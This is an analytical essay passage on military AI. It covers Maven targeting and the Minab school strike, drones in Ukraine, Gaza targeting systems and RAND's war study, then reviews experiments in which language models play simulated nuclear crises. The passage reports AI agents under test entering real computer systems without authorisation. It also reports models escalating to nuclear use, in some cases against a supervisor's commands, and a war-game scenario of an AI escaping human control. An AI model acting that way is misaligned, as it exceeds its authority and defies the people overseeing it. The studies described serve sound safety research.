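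Maven comes between the incoming intelligence and the later reviews. It combines more than 150 kinds of data on one display, and staff use it to rank targets and plan strikes. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that preparing target lists used to take hours, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes in the Iran campaign. The system now includes large language models, and Scharre thinks the campaign was probably the first significant use of such models on a battlefield.

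Arquilla calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each one. The Air Force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 an hour, which would leave less than four seconds. But these times apply only if one team considers the targets one after another. At 500 a day, ten teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each target, and staff could have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

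If a careful check for civilians takes two hours, an army needs 125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts to check 500 targets a day. Before the war, Central Command, the headquarters that ran the American campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Working an eight-hour shift, that person could have checked four targets a day.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base by 2017 and had a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting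 database. The site therefore went into Maven with its old military label and came out as a recommended target.

In March, Reuters (2026) reported that it was unclear how old data had ended up in use. Independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to KEYT, but the Pentagon had not published them by late September. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry. In the Los Angeles Times, they blame an accumulation of small failures, including the outdated record, the order for an overwhelming first blow, the cuts to civilian protection and too much reliance on AI. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United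 States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

The false label was years old, and AI did not create it. People made the same mistake without AI in 1999, when American planners looking for a Yugoslav arms agency bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because their databases still had the embassy at its old address. Maven's contribution was probably indirect. It helped staff assemble a very long list very quickly, and some of them expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

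When people wrongly believe that a program is checking their work, they can miss more errors than they would without it. Suppose an analyst and a program each miss one bad record in ten, independently of each other. Together they should miss one in a hundred. But if the program checks nothing, and the analyst relaxes because of it and misses three in ten, the real failure rate is thirty times what people at headquarters think it is. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

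This looks rather like the factories whose owners bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. In 2017 the Pentagon began the project that led to Maven, but it made the system central to its operations only in the year or so before the strike. Even then, Maven had sped up only the middle of the kill chain. The database feeding it was still unreliable, and there were fewer people to check its output. This supports the view that armies adopt new technology slowly, though here the delay was more dangerous than the Royal Navy's with radio, since an army that speeds up its targeting before it has reliable data and adequate checks can do more damage than one that waits.

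### Did the bombing work?

Arquilla concludes that AI-aided bombing of Iran failed in the same way as earlier campaigns against enemy homelands. American bombers flattened North Korea's cities, but the war ended in a draw. They bombed North Vietnam for years, and the United States still lost. He concedes that 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999. In 2001 the Taliban held out under bombing for weeks, until American aircraft began supporting Afghan fighters on the ground. He goes too far when he says bombing did little for the ground forces in the Gulf War, but most of his list is hard to dispute.

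Iran responded to the attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow outlet from the Persian Gulf that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. American aircraft could not reopen it. After the ceasefire, the United States blockaded Iranian ports, and in September it began a series of limited, unannounced air strikes, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026). In early December Iran was still claiming that tankers had hit mines in the strait. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" with the best blockade in naval history. Central Command estimated in November that the blockade had kept more than $30 billion of Iranian oil off the market.

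Most independent assessments are less favourable than Trump's. Schmitt, in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, called the air campaign tactically impressive. But according to Small Wars Journal's summary of his argument, the strikes failed to coerce Iran because its decentralised leadership adapted quickly to the death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After that, the United States could only threaten more of what Iran had already survived. An essay in Breaking Defense (2026) adds that Iran only had to convince Americans, who had much less at stake, that victory was not worth the trouble, and could do so without causing more destruction than it suffered.

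Clausewitz likewise attributed the limits of real wars to their political purposes. Maven helped the Americans destroy more targets, but it did not make the aim more valuable to them or less valuable to Iran. Political purpose explains the outcome to date better than the quality of either side's software.

Some people think air power can do more. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general whom the Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* criticises, wrote in 2020 that a war with Iran could be "sharp and short". A more modest case, made in Military Strategy Magazine, is that bombing may well be enough if the purpose is to wreck nuclear sites and missile forces for some years and the attacker accepts having to do it again. By that standard, the campaign could count as a success. The disagreement is largely about what the war was for, which suggests that politics still decides what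 counts as winning.

Arquilla's conclusion also doesn't show that Maven worked badly. If Iran would have held out whether it lost 5,000 targets or 15,000, even a perfect targeting system could not have changed the result. The same system might matter far more against an enemy that depends on things bombs can destroy, such as a fleet carrying an invasion force across the Taiwan Strait. The Iran war is good evidence that better targeting doesn't enable bombing to force a determined government to give in, though it is weak evidence about how much AI would add in other kinds of battle.

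### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Ukraine is a better place to look for counteraction, because both armies have been responding to each other since 2022. Most of their drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, so each side tries to jam the other's links. If the link breaks after the pilot has chosen a target, software on many Ukrainian drones now flies them the last few hundred metres. Ukraine also builds long-range drones that can travel about 600 miles without satellite navigation. They find their way by comparing their camera images with stored satellite pictures, as Scharre explains.

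AI is only one way to counter jamming. Both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the pilot's signals and leaves no radio link to jam. Jamming doesn't stop drones that steer themselves or trail a fibre, but nets can, so soldiers have hung nets over roads and gun positions.

These cycles can be very short. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Within six weeks, Russian jamming had cut this to 6%. Excalibur doesn't use AI, but it shows how quickly a competent enemy can make an advanced weapon ineffective. If a weapon takes six months to reach a whole army and the enemy can counter it in six weeks, it will have lost much of its effect before most soldiers have it. Software updates reach an army much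 faster than shells do, so an improvement may reach soldiers before the enemy adapts, but the enemy can update its software too.

Autonomy has spread slowly, even under this pressure. In September 2024, after a visit to Ukraine, Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones there were remotely piloted. Nearly two years later, he still described most of the world's drones as remotely piloted or capable of only simple automation. Ukraine has a strong reason to automate further, since it makes thousands more drones than it has trained pilots. Arquilla says that one operator now often guides several drones to the battle area, which saves a good deal of labour, but the operator still picks the targets before AI takes over for the attack.

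Ukraine adopted the cheap drones themselves much faster. It produces about four million a year, and they now cause most Russian casualties. So a country fighting for survival can shorten the usual delay by years, at least for a weapon that small workshops can build from commercial parts. A weapon that needs a new kind of factory, or that soldiers do not yet trust, may take longer even when the country is desperate.

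Arquilla credits Ukraine's AI drones with helping to hold the Russians to a slower advance than the British managed on the Somme in 1916. AI's contribution is hard to measure, because mines, artillery and ordinary piloted drones slowed them too. The comparison is also apt because an officer who had studied 1916 would have recognised much of this war. With drones always overhead, neither side can easily gather enough troops to break through, much as machine guns and artillery once made it deadly to cross open ground.

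### Target lists in Gaza

Israel used AI in Gaza mainly to find more targets. Its system Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", recommends places to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that during the fighting of 2021 a machine produced 100 a day. The Israeli air force used to have to pause or slow its bombing when it ran out of targets. With AI, it could keep bombing for as long as the government wanted.

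The best-known account of AI in the Gaza war comes from the Israeli magazine +972, which interviewed six intelligence officers for a report in April 2024. They said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds confirming a name before approving an attack. A check had found the system wrong about one time in ten. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check their sources.

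Arquilla takes the tens of thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza as proof that people approving strikes tend to defer to the machine. If the officers' account is right, some did. But the officers also told +972 that their superiors had allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant, which the military also disputed. As with the missile launcher and the bus, people still had to decide how much harm to bystanders mattered. Under a rule that permissive, strikes would have killed many civilians even if Lavender had never made a mistake. Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about judgement fits Gaza well, though the judgement that mattered most was the policy on civilian deaths rather than an officer's assessment of each case.

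A faster supply of targets did not settle the war either. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of bombing and ground fighting, Hamas had lost most of its leaders but still controlled part of Gaza.

### Four competitions

Observers can easily read too much into wars like these, because each involves many factors besides AI. Burdette and six colleagues at RAND (2026) tried a different approach in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They divided warfare into four contests that come up in almost any campaign and asked how AI would affect each.

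The first contest is between quantity and quality. RAND expects AI to favour quantity, because it makes cheap drones more capable. ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes a case in which 950 simple drones defeat a force of better ones "every time", according to a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. The model is the work of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. Suppose *x* expensive drones fight *y* cheap ones. Each expensive drone destroys cheap ones at a rate *a*, and each cheap drone destroys expensive ones at a rate *b*. The losses on each side then depend on the size of the other:

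d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*

It follows that *ax*² − *by*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the larger of *ax*² and *by*² wins. Force size is squared because a larger force both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. If 100 expensive drones, each four times as effective, meet 300 cheap ones, the expensive side has a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000 and the cheap side has 300² = 90,000. The cheap drones win with about 224 left. The expensive ones would have to be more than nine times as effective to win.

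"Every time" is therefore too strong, since enough quality can still beat quantity. The square law also assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone and that no two waste shots on the same one. If the drones met only in separate duels, strength would depend on *ax* and *by*, and the expensive side would win by 400 to 300. Cheap drones need good coordination to benefit from their numbers, which AI might provide. The equations also leave out jamming. If every drone in a swarm has the same weakness, the enemy may be able to disable them all at once.

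According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, RAND also finds that AI will help armies find things by combining data from many sensors quickly, but can also help the other side hide by running elaborate deceptions. Minab makes such deception plausible, because if an outdated record could make a school look like a naval base by accident, an enemy could plant false records deliberately. Governments worried about their nuclear deterrents might take some comfort from the finding that AI can help forces hide.

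RAND still favours a mixture of central and dispersed control, in which a commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. AI could push an army towards central control by giving a general enough information to manage every platoon, or towards dispersed control by helping a platoon that has lost contact to make good decisions alone. Iran's response to losing its supreme leader is a recent example of the value of dispersed control when an enemy targets the leadership.

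The last contest is between cyber attack and defence. RAND thinks AI could make networks more resilient in the long term by helping defenders work faster and at larger scale, though some attacks will always succeed. The period before that is harder, because once an AI model can find flaws in old software, defenders have to repair that software everywhere before attackers get a similar model. Scharre cites an April 2026 estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the best AI cyber capabilities of the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

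RAND advises the United States to assume that its enemies will be sophisticated and will adapt, and not to count on having AI first. Ukraine's experience supports this. But in three of the four contests, the findings depend on both sides having useful AI and enough time to respond. The study examines counteraction when AI is a tool, and it can't show whether counteraction would still work if one side's machines were far more intelligent than the other's.

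### Do cheap drones and AI level the field?

Scharre argues that the Iran war was America's first experience of an era in which it no longer has a technological advantage. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killing seven American service members and destroying or damaging at least eight aircraft. One was a $300 million E-3 radar plane, and its loss left the United States with only 15. AI may also have helped Iran. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that a Shanghai company, MizarVision, had published satellite images of American bases with AI-generated labels, and that Iran later struck some of the sites. The images were free for anyone to use, though the timing doesn't prove that Iran used them.

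Much of Scharre's argument is about prices. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, or only $7,000 by some recent estimates. Firing the interceptor can still be worthwhile, because its price should be compared with the damage the drone would do. If the drone has even a 2% chance of destroying a $300 million aircraft, the expected loss is $6 million. But interceptors run out, so material limits applied to the richest country in the war as well as the poorest. By June the United States had used roughly half its Patriots and between 50% and 80% of its THAAD interceptors, and Scharre expects replacing them to take years.

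The defender's costs are already falling. A new interceptor called Merops costs about $15,000, less than half as much as a $35,000 Shahed, though still about twice as much as a $7,000 one. If the United States can make enough of them, the advantage Iran had in the spring of 2026 may be temporary. Iran spent four decades building that advantage, though its drones surprised many people in 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the drone programme back to the Mohajer-1 of 1985, which Iran used to observe Iraqi troops on the front line.

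The United States has been slow to follow. Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced hundreds. The US Army is buying about 50,000 drones, one for every 80 that Ukraine makes in a year. Scharre blames much of the delay on culture and bureaucracy, and an older case supports him. The Pentagon took years to invest seriously in vehicles that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half once the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made them a priority in 2007.

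AI software has spread faster than drones within the Pentagon. About three million of its staff and contractors have access to large language models, and more than a million have used them. The department has also set up a board that meets monthly to waive rules that slow the adoption of AI. But widespread use of chatbots does not mean that the military has reorganised around them. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2026) study recommends recruiting technically skilled people as fighters as well as headquarters staff, and treating autonomous drones as the hard problem that drives wider change.

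Scharre is persuasive about drones, but two of his claims about AI seem to conflict. He says that Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, and that soon every army and armed group will have similar tools, so the winner will be whoever learns to use them best. He also says that total computing power will determine a country's strength in AI, much as factories determined its strength in the industrial age. Both can be true of AI as a tool, because a small state needs only a modest amount of computing power to guide drones or sort satellite images. But if AGI ran whole forces, a state with 50 times as many advanced chips could run about 50 times as many planners, analysts and engineers. AI could therefore reduce the largest powers' advantage at first, then greatly increase it once AGI runs whole forces.

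Scharre also assumes that people, whether in governments or armed groups, decide whom to attack. But in 2026, AI agents under test entered real computer systems without authorisation, which is early evidence that a person may not always have decided to launch an attack.

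## Experiments: how people and AI models behave in simulated crises

The AI agents that entered real computer systems in 2026 were supposed to be taking tests, and they were not acting for any government. Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. These experiments bear on the second of the three stages, in which AGI runs a state's forces on its behalf. Almost everything historians know about crises comes from the behavior of people, who bluff, lose their tempers and sometimes back down. That record will remain useful if AI commanders respond to pressure in the same way. Otherwise it will be weaker evidence about the wars they direct, even if governments still choose the aims.

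Counting how often a model chooses force can't show whether the history of war would still be a reliable guide, because human leaders also differ in how readily they use force. In 1962 Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba, but he chose a blockade. The patterns historians use mostly describe how behaviour changes with circumstances. For instance, governments concede more as their losses in a war grow. To test a pattern like that, researchers would have to give people and models the same crisis and then vary it, which very few have done.

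### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the copies chose from 27 actions, including sending messages, making trade agreements, launching cyberattacks and using nuclear weapons. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers ran each model about ten times from each starting point.

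All five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to the summary of the study in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). But some of the jumps to violence were sudden and hard to predict. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that its developers had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, so such training probably restrained the other models.

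*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with two simple changes that a user could make without technical skill, and the models escalated much less. The 2024 result therefore depended on the instructions as well as the models, and different instructions might have led to more or less escalation.

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included human players. In it, 214 national security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated how such teams would respond. People and models agreed considerably on the overall approach but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. Later papers sometimes cite the study as proof that models are more aggressive than experts, which is a stronger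 claim than the one in its summary.

The study's most interesting result is that describing some of the simulated players as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. In real crises, it matters a good deal who is in charge. A model that can't imitate this difference is a poor substitute for human players, but a state that put such a model in command might be easier to predict than one whose policy depends on who won the last election.

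### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who had earlier argued that strategy is a product of evolved human minds, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having far more nuclear weapons and the other a far larger army.

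In every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions that Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist who had popularised scenarios. The lowest eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. Above them was a return to the positions held before the crisis, followed by 11 steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The top ten were nuclear, from a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models read a description of each action but did not see the numbers Payne used to rank them.

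Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. In the one game without tactical nuclear use, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and did no more than hint at nuclear weapons.

The 95% figure has caused some confusion because the paper gives it for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and also for games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for threats. The count of "use" is also slightly inflated because it includes every step from the first tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities.

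Reporting the percentage of games that included a nuclear strike can also make rare choices look common. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had a 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, about 95% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.91³¹). The models therefore did not choose nuclear strikes at every opportunity. But a real crisis also involves many choices, and a single nuclear strike would be a catastrophe even if many restrained decisions came before it.

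In some 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models took was to return to their original positions, which they did 45 times. At other times they reduced the violence without conceding anything. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

### What deadlines did

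Nine of the games were open-ended, with no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its most extreme action in a typical open-ended game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, while in a typical game with a deadline it was to threaten to destroy cities. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a deadline.

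In one 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had predicted from this record that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack at most. This is a small-scale structural break, because GPT-5.2's reason for restraint, that it could still recover on a later turn, was about to disappear. Gemini had plenty of data on its opponent and had information about the deadline, but it still extrapolated from the earlier turns.

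Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not have been the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read about a plot to overthrow the government and that all options had to be considered. That wording might have made GPT-5.2 more violent even without a deadline.

People also gamble near the end when they are losing. An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, since losing by two is no worse than losing by one. Payne had once expected machines to lack the human habit of gambling when losing. These models did gamble, but calculating the odds could have led them to the same choice, so we can't tell from the games whether they have the habit.

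### What the rules rewarded

The game itself may have produced some of the violence. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, focuses on a rule that Payne added to imitate the fog of war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. These accidents happened 46 times. They caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, and in both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

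Payne reports all this too, but he treats the results as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to go further than Claude. According to the critique, Claude may just have been luckier. That is a fair point, because in 10 of its 14 games Claude's highest action was a threat against cities, two steps below strategic nuclear war, and one bad accident could have ended its clean record.

The scoring might explain why nobody made concessions, which accidents can't. Territory moved towards the side that took the more escalatory action, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A side therefore gained more territory by escalating further, whatever the other side did. Heavier fighting wore down both sides' forces, and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose strategic nuclear war at once. But a side that made a concession lost territory immediately.

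Payne's scoring also left little room for the kind of peaceful bargain that James Fearon describes, because one side's gain was the other's loss and the players could not end the game by dividing the territory. An experienced diplomat might also have refused to make concessions under those rules, but we can't tell because no people played this game.

Payne has an answer to critics who say that the Cold War setting determined how the models behaved. Each model played both countries and kept much the same style in either role, while different models behaved quite differently under identical rules. The rules encouraged escalation but didn't force it, and the best example is the long, quiet game between the two copies of GPT-5.2.

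### How much the question matters

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single recommendation instead of having them play for territory. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by inserting different real countries and extra sentences. They asked each of eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

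For the escalation questions, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Each model recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its answers, and nearly all of these were threats. The model that recommended nuclear use most often, a version of Gemini, did so in 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

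This looks far more peaceful than Payne's tournament, but some of the difference probably comes from asking once instead of 31 times. If every choice carried a 1.9% chance of a nuclear strike, independent of the others, a game of 31 choices would have about a 45% chance of at least one. The choices are unlikely to be independent and equally dangerous, since a crisis usually gets worse before anyone considers nuclear weapons, so this is only a rough estimate.

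Models often answered the same escalation question differently when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed on 43% of the questions. Even a model that chose the same option 85% of the time on every question would give five matching answers on about 44% of them. But it would give at least four matching answers on about 84%, and the models in the study did so on only 67%. They seem to have had firm preferences on some questions and to have been close to guessing on others.

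Some changes in the question ought to affect the answer. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. A human adviser might do the same. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend nuclear options when advising North Korea. This could be a prejudice picked up from news reports or a reasonable judgement about a country with weak conventional forces. Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell which from their study design.

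Language should matter much less. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a contest between two fictional countries. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expected to win. A nuclear strike would guarantee victory, and the other side could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality.

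In the version where the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 trials in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Touchent then kept the instructions in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of trials when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The 93% figure is worrying because the model presumably already reasoned in English, yet telling it to do so more than doubled the launch rate.

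When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike and the millions of people who would die. Touchent suspects that Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons with their victims more closely than English ones do, though nobody outside the company can check the model's training data. If this is right, the memory of Hiroshima affects the model's behavior only when it reasons in a particular language. Language also affects people's moral choices, though less strongly. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they consider the dilemma in a foreign language.

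Five of the nine models launched in most trials in every language. A larger Claude model, Opus 4.6, launched in 90% of English trials when its country would otherwise lose, but never when its country was level or ahead. A historian of deterrence would find that behaviour fairly easy to understand. The models therefore don't share a single way of handling a crisis that could be compared with a human one.

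### People under pressure

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 American political-military war games, many of them with senior officials, and found that the human players were usually very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models look violent by comparison. But the American games did not award territory for escalation, so the different rules, and not only the different players, could explain the gap.

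Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies of language models, has better evidence on what pushes people to attack. With Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, she ran a war game with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams learned that they had a secret way to disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system by cyberattack, some that their own system might be vulnerable, some both, and some neither. All the teams faced the same crisis, so the researchers could compare them.

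The vulnerable teams did not immediately rush to use nuclear weapons. Many strategists would expect them to strike first for fear of losing the ability to retaliate, the kind of fear Fearon worries about. The teams with a cyberweapon were more dangerous, because they became overconfident and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerability caused a slower problem by encouraging teams to give junior commanders authority to launch or to automate the decision. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib predict much the same response from governments that fear AGI.

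This result fits Schneider's wider conclusion, in the chapter that Alnajar quotes, that fear leads to pre-emption less often than anger or overconfidence does. If that holds outside the games, a government falling behind in AI may be less likely to attack than the bargaining models imply, and the leading government may be more dangerous than they imply. But the players knew that their own families were safe, and a president who believed that his country would soon be defenceless might feel a kind of fear that experiments can't create.

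Overconfidence does not seem to be limited to people, even if machines might not get angry. In one of Payne's games, Claude had a large lead over GPT-5.2 one turn from the deadline and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. All three models also sometimes badly underestimated how far their opponents would escalate.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, players act as the American president's senior security advisers. The games follow a format that RAND developed for nuclear crises in the 1990s. One scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with deadly cyberattacks that seem to involve AI agents. Players found it hard to choose a response until they knew whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI that had escaped human control was responsible. They could use familiar threats and sanctions against a government, but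 they had far fewer ideas for stopping software running on computers around the world. Shutting it down might require help from rivals such as China.

The players' first difficulty is an old one, since deterrence has always depended on knowing whom to threaten, but AI would make it worse. Their second is newer, because an uncontrolled AI has no capital to bomb and perhaps no leader to negotiate with. These exercises are small-group discussions with nothing to compare them against. They are useful for finding gaps in a government's plans, but they can't show how likely such a crisis is or what a real president would do.

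### What a game can show

People who design a war game decide much of what can happen in it. In May 1942 Japanese officers rehearsed their attack on Midway, and the umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two of their aircraft carriers. A senior admiral overruled him and reduced the losses to one. In the actual battle a month later, American aircraft sank four. But games can prepare people well for possibilities the designers have thought of. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet, said that officers at the Naval War College had played through the war with Japan so often that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them.

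*The Knowledge Trap*, an essay on AI and war games, argues that every scoring rule assumes a theory of success. If a game shows the effects of air strikes immediately but keeps public support fixed, players will learn to think about air strikes and neglect public support. The essay warns that AI trained on such games and on standard military writing could repeat these blind spots quickly and with apparent precision. A machine strategist could then be a poor guide to a new kind of war because it had learned the old kind too well.

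*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that training texts help explain why models escalate. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after the first few explosions. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts only in private meetings that are missing from the training texts. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training two otherwise identical models on different texts.

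They also argue that games between models cannot replace war games, because they provide data about the models rather than about human judgement. This is right if the aim is to understand a crisis between human leaders, which is still the most likely kind. But a researcher who wants to know how machine commanders would behave needs data about the models. Even then, today's models are not the ones a state would put in command of its forces in ten years, and newer models have already replaced the ones that Payne tested.

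We also can't safely extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones. In the version of Touchent's English test where the country was already winning, the smallest Claude model launched in 7% of trials, the middle one in 40% and the largest in none. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any of them, and its training might have left it with little of the human caution or bluster that current models learn from books. We therefore can't tell from experiments with today's models whether a superintelligence would behave like a person.

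### Results that would change the argument

Researchers could still learn a good deal about the second stage if they gave people and models the same crisis, allowed both to make deals, and varied how much each side would lose by fighting. Suppose human teams settled 30% of crises when the losses from war would be small and 80% when they would be large. If models settled 20% and 70%, they would be more warlike than people, but a historian could still use the human pattern with an adjustment. If models settled 55% in both cases, they would match the human average, but their settlement rate would no longer rise with the losses from war. That result would count against continuity, and a study that reported only averages would miss it.

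An experimenter could test whether a model's fighting serves a political purpose by having it fight for territory and then telling it halfway through that the government no longer wants the territory. If the model stopped fighting, and kept doing so in longer and more confusing games, that would support the view that machines can serve a state's aims as generals do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports simulations in which models used nuclear weapons in violation of a supervisor's commands. If this kept happening as models improved, it would be stronger evidence of a break with history than a high rate of escalation, because some human governments have also escalated readily.

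Testing for counteraction requires many games in a row, so that the loser has time to learn. Payne's results are discouraging. When Claude moved beyond the lower steps of the ladder, it usually acted more harshly than it had announced, and its opponents did not adjust even though they could see its recent record. But they had only one game at a time in which to notice the pattern. Researchers could pair a strong model with a much weaker one for hundreds of games, see whether the weaker one ever found an effective reply, and then widen the gap. If weaker models stopped adapting once the gap reached a certain size, that would be a warning about superintelligence, though the critical size might be different in a real war with more room to hide.

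Games are much less useful for testing slow adoption and material limits. In Payne's tournament, both countries had their missiles from the first turn, and neither had to persuade its generals to let a machine command the missiles.

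## Scenarios and forecasts of war after AGI

Writers on war after AGI can either assume that AGI arrives and work out what would follow, or estimate how likely it is and when it will come. Weisiger (2025) takes the first approach in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He studies war rather than computers and says he can't judge with confidence how likely AGI is to arrive soon, so he asks only how it would affect international security if it did.

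A forecast assigns a probability to an event that people can later check. A common measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's average score over a hundred questions is much better evidence of their accuracy than a single score.

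A scenario can't be scored for accuracy as a forecast can, because its author doesn't claim that it will happen. Readers can ask whether the events follow from the starting assumptions, which assumption matters most, and whether the scenario exposes a danger that planners had missed. These questions are the best way to judge Herman Kahn's scenarios of nuclear war.

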